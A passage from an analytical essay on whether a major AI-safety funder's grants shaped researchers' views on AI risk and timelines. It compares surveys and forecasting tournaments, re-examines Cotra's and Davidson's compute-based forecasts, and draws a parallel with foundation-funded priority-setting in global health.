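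People also disagree about tactics. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, rather than from "splashy public communications". He thought public argument was a small part of what was needed, though perhaps a necessary one. Yudkowsky and Soares took close to the opposite approach in 2025 with their popular book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An organisation seeking money for that kind of public campaign has to change the funder's mind about what works, even if they agree on the risk.

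Muehlhauser has said that the funder's grantees often argue for different and sometimes opposite policies, which is good evidence that the funder does not require them to agree on policy. When he posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies, readers questioned some of the names, and he had to remove two journalists whose publication the funder had never supported. The mistake doesn't undermine his general point, but it shows how easily an outsider could mistake an independent critic for a grantee willing to speak out.

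Grantees can also lose funding without having offended anyone. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected organisations for the unpleasant surprise. A director watching this would learn that it is safer to work on something central to the donor's plans, and might stop publishing doubts about those plans.

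### The dissent that nobody sees

We know about all four cases because somebody published. A researcher who dropped an awkward paper after their director discouraged it would have left no trace, and neither would an applicant who decided not to question the funder's strategy. Organisations that lost their funding may have closed and been forgotten. Hobbhahn's grants therefore don't show how many other people stayed silent.

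When a funder's budget is growing quickly, a grantee can be penalized and still receive a larger grant. Epoch's grants roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from $4.1 million to $8.6 million, while the funder's spending on technical AI safety research more than tripled. Epoch does a different kind of work, and grants can cover different numbers of years, so this difference isn't evidence that the funder penalized Epoch. But the increase alone doesn't show that Epoch received as much as it would have if everyone there had agreed with the funder.

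The cases make it hard to believe one strong version of the pressure theory, which is that grantees can expect to lose their grants if they publish a date or risk estimate that differs from the funder's. Epoch got nearly all its donations from the funder, and people there published forecasts both earlier and later than Cotra's. The funder did not cut off Epoch or Apollo. There is much less evidence about grantees who tell the funder that its main programmes are a mistake, and they have the most to lose.

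## Whether researchers without the funder's money hold the same views

People who have never wanted a grant from the funder have no financial reason to agree with it. If its arguments are good, hearing them should still move these people towards its views. Surveys and forecasting projects since 2012 allow a rough comparison. Outsiders have mostly agreed fairly closely with the funder's staff on when powerful AI will arrive, but have been much less worried about it than people in the field.

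### Published AI researchers

AI experts predicted a date much like the funder's before the funder published one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Karnofsky consulted this survey in 2016. Cotra's median of 2050 came years later, so the experts can't have got their dates from her, though their dates may have influenced hers.

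Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run much larger surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040. Grace had finished a 2024 round by October 2025 but had not yet released the results.

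But they asked other respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116. The two events should be nearly the same. People can therefore quote the answer about tasks to argue that AI researchers agree with the funder, or the answer about occupations to argue that they don't.

The answers about risk are also rough. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 per cent for the general version and for one limited to the next 100 years, but 10 per cent for one limited to outcomes caused by people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so that estimate should not have been the highest.

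Carlsmith's original estimate was also 5 per cent, but the match is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace reports that people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence for Grace's point that people already worried about AI did not distort the survey, but it also means that many respondents reached 5 per cent without weighing any detailed argument.

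The median probability that AI researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The funder's staff published all four of their main reports between those surveys, so if the reports had made AI researchers in general more afraid, the figure should have risen. Researchers did move some way towards the funder's outlook in other respects. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 to 70 per cent, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

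Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and Grace and colleagues thank Cotra, Carlsmith and Berger, among many others, for their help. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of it goes to respondents, who get $50 each. The payments are meant to attract people who don't care about the subject. This defence is fair. A funder could influence the wording of the questions more easily than thousands of anonymous answers, but Grace and colleagues tried several wordings and published the results of each.

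In the University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, about 3 per cent brought up existential risk when asked an open question about their worries, according to a secondary account, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This seems to contradict the results above, but someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still mention deepfakes first. In Grace's survey, 86 per cent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The London survey also had a response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Grace's.

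Researchers without the funder's money may also be less worried about AI because they haven't heard the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. A study of whether persuasion explains the shared views would therefore need to include unfunded researchers who have heard the arguments.

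### Sceptics who heard the case

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, rewarding them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts, 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk in general, and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. After months of discussion, the experts and superforecasters had not persuaded each other much.

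The experts were not neutral outsiders either, since about 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament, and eleven people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. It first sought this concerned group through recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked more widely, including at Epoch, which the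 funder supported.

The organisers asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and other material that the funder's staff recommended. The sceptics and the concerned participants argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

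| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even at the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2 per cent) was below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4 per cent). Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation.

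This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the funder's case persuades people who didn't already accept it, and it hardly changed their views. They had understood the case, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary thought that an argument that didn't persuade people with such good records must be far too weak to support the concerned group's estimates. The commenter also pointed out that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. They would have that incentive even without grants.

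But the sceptics had already taken part in a months-long tournament on these questions and still put the risk below 1 per cent, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably been excluded. They also accepted more of the case for concern than those estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, compared with the concerned group's 40 per cent.

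The concerned group and the sceptics differed most over speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report reacted similarly. They accepted most of what he said about building dangerous AI but expected people to cope.

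Open Philanthropy paid for the project and participants earned an hourly rate, so the sceptics spent 80 hours on the funder's money, reading essays by its former co-chief executive, and kept their opinions. This is evidence against the idea that taking the money is enough to change someone's mind, but it is weak evidence about how funding affects people whose salary next year depends on a grant renewal.

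Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups expected to learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Superforecasters rely on people they trust too, so deference is not unique to grantees.

A less demanding audience reacted very differently. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard University talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Newcomers to the subject were particularly likely to change their estimates.

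This audience moved by 20 percentage points in one evening, while the median sceptic moved by 0.02 over two months. But the audience had chosen to come and was already very worried. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares, whose organisation campaigns on the issue, is one of the paper's two authors. Still, these people had no grant at stake in an anonymous questionnaire, so the case for worry can persuade some people without a financial incentive, though it may mostly persuade those already inclined to accept it.

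### Why the comparisons cannot isolate money

People who work on AI safety are far more worried than the outsiders in these studies. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports estimates from staff at AI safety organisations, which one commenter found notably higher than Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate, however, covered only one kind of disaster and only the years to 2070. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) reports a median of 25 per cent among 59 respondents who had attended a meeting on existential security and agreed to publish their answers.

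| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

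The funder's money is not the only possible explanation for the last row. The leaders also differ from the superforecasters in what they have read, whom they talk to and why they chose their jobs. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent is unlikely to spend a career on it or attend a conference about it. A commenter on the leaders' survey, titotal, similarly argued that people who worry about AI's present harms and don't expect AGI soon, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend such a conference.

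If staff in 2021 had been repeating the funder's estimate, their estimates should have been near 5 per cent. Instead, they were more pessimistic than the funder's researcher, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please him and easier to explain by selection.

None of these studies compares funded with unfunded people who are otherwise alike. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, has the same gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The published categories don't show whether a think tank depends on the funder's grants or has never applied for one.

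The panel's early results also show how easy it is to misread a forecast. The institute had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after titotal and others objected, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ because someone certain that AI will progress rapidly could still expect only a quarter of the panel to say so.

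The funder has also helped fund most of this research. It helped pay for Grace's survey, paid for the 2023 project and has given the institute millions of dollars. Almost everyone who has studied the effect of the funder's money has therefore received some of it. This doesn't make the results wrong, and some of them were unwelcome to the funder.

### Researchers at AI companies

Staff at AI companies are a useful comparison because their financial incentives differ from those of AI safety grantees. Staff who own shares in an AI company gain if investors believe that AI will soon transform the economy, but may lose if governments come to believe that it could kill everyone. So if money shaped their opinions, they should expect powerful AI early and play down the danger. Grantees also have a financial interest in early dates, but they gain from high estimates of the danger.

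Both groups benefit from predicting short timelines, so their agreement on them is weak evidence that either is free of financial pressure. Their risk estimates are a better test. According to AI Impacts, the median estimate in 2023 was at least 5 per cent both for respondents in industry and for those in academia, which gives no sign that industry researchers were dismissing the risk.

The evidence is still thin. People in industry were less likely than academics to answer the survey, and many of those who did may have had no involvement with the most powerful models. A company can also benefit from talk of danger if it makes the product sound powerful. Some company staff, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano when they joined OpenAI, came from the same circle as the grantees, so a high estimate from one of them isn't an independent opinion.

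### Who has been right so far

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, unlike those of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest AI training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training it had cost more than $100 million. Spending had passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2030 less than a year after they made it.

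Cotra's prediction of $1 billion by 2025 is hard to check precisely because companies rarely publish these costs, but she was right to expect spending to grow very fast. Her forecast of that growth was much more accurate than the superforecasters'.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

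These misses weaken one argument for the financial explanation, which is that unfunded forecasters expect slower progress than the funder's staff do, and that their view shows what people think when nobody is paying them. The unfunded forecasters were wrong about spending and mathematics. AI did advance quickly, though the funder's staff may also have had an interest in believing that it would.

The most embarrassing forecasts were not typical. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 resolved questions about AI and other risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Knowing more about a subject, or spending more time with people who worry about it, did not generally make the experts more accurate.

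The training costs are also better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Many sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI but doubted that it would escape human control. A superforecaster who learned the cost of GPT-4 would have a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but could still think that people would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it.

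### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would begin before anyone had a grant. Researchers could survey everyone who applies to a large training programme such as MATS, including those it rejects, and follow them for several years. The questions should define AGI, give a date by which the catastrophe would have to happen, and keep the same wording throughout. Grace's questions would do, since thousands of other researchers have already answered them.

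Respondents would have to trust that the funder could never see their answers. A university could hold the names, match them with grant records and employment dates, and delete them before anyone analysed the data. Employment dates matter because the funder mostly lists grants to organisations, so a researcher may start receiving its money through an employer without appearing in its database. The field is small enough for a reader to recognise someone from their job and opinions, so the university should publish results only for large groups.

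The simplest estimate of what a grant does is

effect of a first grant = (change among people who got one) − (change among similar people who did not).

Suppose people who later get a grant start with an average risk estimate of 15 per cent, which rises to 22 per cent two years later. The average for similar people without a grant rises from 12 to 16 per cent. A survey done only at the end would find a gap of 6 percentage points, but 3 of those points existed before the grants and so reflect selection. Both groups rose by at least 4 points, perhaps because of the news, so only the grant recipients' additional 3-point rise could be an effect of the grants.

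Even those 3 points might come from persuasion, because a grant gives someone time to read and puts them in an office with people who know the arguments. To look for pressure, the researchers could compare each person's anonymous answers with what they publish. They could also repeat the questions shortly before a grant comes up for renewal and again after the person moves to a job that doesn't depend on the funder. If people become more worried about AI as renewal approaches and less worried after they leave, pressure is the most likely explanation. Persuasion is more likely if they can explain which argument moved them and still accept it in the new job.

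To detect deference, the survey could ask respondents whose estimate they trust most and which assumption matters most to it.

People the funder has turned down may still hope for a grant and watch what they say, so a study that uses them as the comparison group could underestimate financial pressure. The group should also include some people with secure academic jobs or funding from other donors.

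The study would also need to be large. If individual estimates typically change by about 15 percentage points in either direction, a study with 150 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. Detecting the 3-point effect in the example would take about 400 people in each group. Coefficient Giving made 232 AI safety grants in 2025, and some of them pay for dozens of people, so recruiting that many is possible but would probably take several years. Someone other than the funder should pay for the study, and the researchers should publish their questions and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

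Existing surveys could supply part of this much sooner. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported new answers to a question the institute had first asked its panel in the summer of 2025. The institute could also ask those panelists who paid their salaries between the two surveys. Grace's team has already looked up the citations and employers of hundreds of the researchers it contacted, and could also look up the funders they thank in their papers. That would show whether authors with safety grants are more worried than their colleagues, but not what they thought before their first grant.

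## How shared timelines changed when the forecast came to look too late

Few people in the field now expect transformative AI to take until the 2050s, so Cotra's 2020 median looks too late. This allows a rough test of why others agreed with it. People who found her argument convincing should have changed their dates when evidence against her numbers arrived, some of them before the funder did. Those who held the date because of their grants should have waited until the funder's staff changed theirs. But people who simply trusted Cotra would also have waited, so a late change isn't enough to show that money was the reason.

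### The error in the growth rate

Scott Alexander traced the mistake in a February 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the funder's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
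| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The repeated 3.6 is a coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close.

In the simplified version of Cotra's forecast, effective compute had to grow by 11 orders of magnitude from 2020, which took 20 years at the old rate. At 10.7-fold a year it takes

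11 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10.7 years,

which gives late 2030 instead of 2040. Correcting only the algorithms gives 2032, and correcting only the computation gives 2036.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on an image recognition study that implied a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and she then lowered that rate. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, the simplified forecast would have given a date three or four years earlier, but still four or five years later than with the correct rate. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by then, unlike building the most advanced AI.

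One reader suggested to Alexander that social pressure may have determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander had become less inclined to believe this as he looked into it, because Cotra had almost no other research on algorithms to choose from. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had changed about five other parts of the argument, so she could have reached a different date. That is true, but it doesn't show that she chose her assumptions to please anyone.

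Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of timelines, but anyone can check the arithmetic. He is also generous to Cotra, crediting her with foreseeing the boom in data centres. He agrees with Hobbhahn's criticism that she used fixed values for quantities she was very unsure of. Those fixed values made her forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

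### Davidson's successor model

Cotra had assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve along steady trends. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson replaced those trends with a model in which the speed of progress depends on how much people spend on research and how much of that research AI can do.

Davidson started from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He guessed that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. AI would help to close this gap by speeding up AI research. He estimated that research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20 per cent of its tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40 per cent. Faster research would produce better AI, which would automate more of the research. Investors would also notice what AI was worth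 and spend more on chips and researchers. In his simulations, automation made the move from 20 to 100 per cent about two and a half times quicker. He gave even odds that the move would take less than three years.

These changes moved the median to 2043, from 2052 or 2053 in Cotra's model, even though Davidson assumed a higher requirement of 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the time. The model's range was still very wide, with a 10 per cent chance of full automation before 2030 and about an 11 per cent chance that it would not arrive this century. Davidson thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely.

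He already had some of the evidence that later undermined the forecast. He cited an estimate from Epoch, a grantee, that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year, and he suspected that language models were improving even faster. This made him take the possibility of very fast progress more seriously. But by Alexander's account, the model still assumed a gain of only about 30 per cent a year.

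Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but Crox needed two changes to reach that date. Faster growth alone moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research, which implied that full automation needed about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. The measured growth rates therefore explain only about half of the shift, and the other half rests on a guess that is much harder to check.

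### The dates in order

The table combines Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with those of people outside the funder's staff. The medians are for slightly different events. Kokotajlo's first median, for example, is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome.

| Date | Forecaster | Median | Tie to the funder at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Cotra | 2050 | Staff |
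| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Not staff |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | about 2060 | Co-chief executive |
| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | Not staff |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | Not staff |
| August 2022 | Cotra | 2040 | Staff |
| Late 2022 | Hobbhahn | 2041 | Helped found Epoch, a grantee |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | At OpenAI, which got a grant in 2017 |
| January 2023 | Davidson's model | 2043 | Staff |
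| December 2023 | Hobbhahn | 2030 or earlier | Founded Apollo Research, a grantee |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | Not staff |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Not staff |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Not staff |
| April 2025 | Erdil | 2045 | At Epoch, a grantee, until that month |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | end of 2030 | Not staff |
| January 2026 | Lifland | 2035 | Not staff |

People marked "Not staff" may still receive the funder's money through an employer. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April 2025 medians are the ones they held when they published *AI 2027*. Its title comes from the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than either median.

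Cotra's latest statements suggest that she still finds AI moving faster than she expects. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later. But when she scored her 2025 forecasts, also in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated its revenue. Her median date for the arrival of transformative AI was once 2050. She now expects AI that outdoes the best remote workers by the early 2030s. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan…* (2026), she told Rob Wiblin that by 2050 the world could well have changed as much again as it has since people were hunter-gatherers.

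Karnofsky's median of about 2060 dates from 2021. By July 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. That view sounds urgent but doesn't include a date. Anthropic had given one in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood, one of Coefficient Giving's large grantees, published a sceptical reply, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Coefficient Giving has no official median, but Berger admitted in March 2026 that people with short timelines had been the better forecasters.

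### Who followed whom

If grantees had been waiting for the funder to change its forecast, their dates should have stayed near 2050 until August 2022 and then moved towards 2040. The few records that exist don't fit this pattern. In 2017, most forecasts at an Oxford institute the funder supported were already earlier than 2050. Kokotajlo's forecasts in early 2020 implied a median of about 2050, and by November his median was 2030. GPT-3 and Cotra's draft both came out in between. Whether or not the draft influenced him, his median moved away from the draft's.

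Lifland is closer to the usual idea of following the funder, since his 2021 dates were roughly Karnofsky's. But he says he was also discounting the views of people in AI safety, whom he suspected of leaning towards short timelines. He first moved to 2050, a month before Cotra's revision, after AI did much better than he and other forecasters had expected on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He is less sure why he later moved to 2038, but mentions GPT-4 and perhaps having thought more about Cotra's revision. He attributes his next move, to 2035, partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Evidence, deference and the people around him may all have changed his forecast within three years, and he doesn't mention a grant as a reason for any of the changes.

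Cotra also shortened her timeline before ChatGPT, while she was still at Open Philanthropy (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She had decided that AI wouldn't need to automate all of science to transform the world, because automating most AI research would soon lead to the rest. She also thought that training AI to do this research might require only short tasks. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that brings the forecast forward by almost two years in the simplified version. None of these changes directly corrected the rate at which algorithms improve, the number that turned out to matter most.

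She thanked Kokotajlo and Christiano, among others, for discussions behind these changes. She also worried about her own motives. Most of her friends felt strongly that AI was coming soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long. Hardly anyone had said they were too short, though most economists would have. In this case, the field was putting social pressure on the funder's own analyst. But she also had a reason to move slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable.

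The new date had little effect on the grants. Cotra thought that, in principle, more money should go to AI because of it, but Open Philanthropy's staff already couldn't find and assess enough good uses for the money it wanted to spend. An applicant would therefore have gained little by changing their forecast from 2050 to 2040 when Cotra did.

Publication dates also make the funder's staff look slower than they were. Davidson's basic model already existed in December 2021, and some outsiders saw his work before the public did. The *Takeoff speeds report* thanks Hobbhahn, Erdil, Yudkowsky and Soares for feedback, and Epoch's staff for coding the model. Kokotajlo wrote most of the public description of how the model works. By 2023 it was hard to separate the funder's forecast from the grantees'. Timelines held in private could be even shorter, as in the confidential talk of 2018. Cotra wrote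 in 2022 that she would now be "less sheepish" about expressing urgency when recruiting people.

After November 2022, the order in which people changed their timelines is much weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Grantees, the funder and everyone else saw ChatGPT and then GPT-4 at the same time, so they could have shortened their timelines together without listening to one another. Timelines have since moved together in both directions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how many experts lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them again within months. Wiblin's example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and had completely reversed his view two months later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median for AI that a company would rather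 keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from new models.

People also tend to remember the forecasts that now look good. They often cite Kokotajlo's 2030 forecast in arguments about the funder, but not the Oxford participant's median of 2024, though both were earlier than the funder's. Kokotajlo has moved his AGI median from 2027 to the end of 2030. If Alexander had written his retrospective in the autumn of 2025, when many people were lengthening their timelines, the early forecasters might have looked less impressive.

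Almost everyone in the table is known for forecasting AI, and such people have more reason than most to form their own view. There is no similar record for grantees who run training programmes or work on policy. The reaction to Crox's recalculation in 2025 offers a small clue. If many people had based their dates on the funder's model, a version that gave 2030 should have been widely discussed. Instead, one reader was puzzled that nobody was discussing it, and two others said they had missed it. By then most people had probably shortened their timelines because of the AI they were using and the people they talked to, without going back to the model.

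## Foundation-funded analysis that set priorities in global health

Measurements exposed the main error in Cotra's forecast about five years after she published it. In global health, critics have had decades to look for mistakes, because foundations and development banks have paid for both health programmes and the analysis that ranks them since the 1970s. Critics have got some mistakes corrected and are still arguing about others.

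### Rockefeller and selective primary health care

In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and approved a declaration on primary health care. They wanted basic care for everyone, including clean water, enough food, health education and a say for local people. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, had spent two years preparing governments for it. Their slogan was "Health for All by the Year 2000".

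A year later the Rockefeller Foundation held a small conference at its centre in Bellagio, Italy, to look for more cost-effective strategies. The organisers included the heads of the World Bank and the US government's aid agency, according to Cueto's (2004) history of the dispute that followed. They based the meeting on a paper by Julia Walsh of Harvard and Kenneth Warren of the Rockefeller Foundation. Warren, like Cotra later, was a funder's employee.

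In *Selective Primary Health Care*, Walsh and Warren called the Alma-Ata goal "above reproach" but thought it unaffordable. As an interim strategy, they proposed targeting a few diseases. They ranked infections by how common they were, how much illness and death they caused, and how easily health workers could control them. Malaria went into the top group, with measles, diarrhoea and three others, because it was common, caused a lot of severe illness and was fairly cheap to control. Roundworm ranked lower because it killed very few of the billion people it infected. Lassa fever killed at least 30 per cent of patients in the known outbreaks, but it also ranked lower because nobody knew how it spread.

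They then imagined a mobile team serving a rural African area of 500,000 people. Every four to six months it would bring vaccines, malaria drugs and packets of salts for treating diarrhoea. If it reached half the children and mothers, they expected measles deaths to fall by at least 50 per cent and diarrhoea deaths by 25 to 30 per cent. They put the cost at $0.25 a year for each inhabitant and $200 to $250 for each child's death prevented, which implies

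($0.25 × 500,000) ÷ $200–250 = 500–625 deaths prevented a year.

Walsh and Warren's median cost for basic care from village health workers was $700 per death prevented. But the projects behind that median ranged from $144 to $20,000, and the cheapest, at Narangwal in India, prevented infant deaths for less than they assumed the mobile team would. They acknowledged that nobody had tried a programme like theirs, so they were comparing assumptions about it with the results of real projects, including bad ones. Because they counted only deaths, a programme against river blindness, which disables far more people than it kills, scored almost nothing.

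UNICEF adopted the approach under James Grant, who became its head in January 1980. Grant's version consisted of oral rehydration, breastfeeding, immunisation and monitoring children's growth. It left out malaria drugs for children, which Walsh and Warren had recommended. The World Bank and US agencies gave priority to some of Grant's four measures, especially vaccines and rehydration.

Kenneth Newell, a WHO official who had helped to design the Alma-Ata approach, called the selective approach a "counter-revolution" and wanted governments to reject it. Rifkin and Walt (1986) summarise other objections in *Why Health Improves*. Berman thought the costing too simple for such complicated problems. Banerji complained that people whose diseases were not targeted would get nothing, and that foreign and elite interests were overruling the majority. Unger and Killingsworth suggested that donors liked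 the selective approach partly because it produced results they could record.

Some of those results were impressive. In Colombia, the share of infants vaccinated against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 9 per cent in 1975 to 87 per cent in 1990, and infant mortality fell. That is good evidence for vaccination, but the critics mainly worried about the rest of health care. Health managers in Ghana, interviewed for *Primary healthcare implementation in practice*, thought the interim strategy had become permanent, partly because of donors. In April 2026, *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum* still described the two approaches as competing visions.

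The Rockefeller Foundation also published evidence for the other side. In 1985 it released a report, co-edited by Walsh and Warren, on why China, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala were so healthy for their incomes. According to the Good Health at Low Cost research team's *Introduction* (2011), the contributors credited education, political commitment and fairness as well as medical services. They agreed with the Alma-Ata view that primary care was more than a way to deliver a package of treatments. The places were chosen because they had succeeded, so the report couldn't show that other poor countries would do as well by copying them. Still, the foundation, Walsh and Warren had published work that made their own earlier plan look too narrow.

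### The World Bank and the DALY

Walsh and Warren had left out disability because it was hard to measure. In 1992 the World Bank, which was putting more money into health, commissioned a study that would include it. For that study, Chris Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the WHO estimated the effects of more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020). The Bank used the results in its 1993 *World Development Report*, which recommended packages of cost-effective treatments for countries at different levels of development.

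Murray and Lopez measured health loss in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its severity weight).

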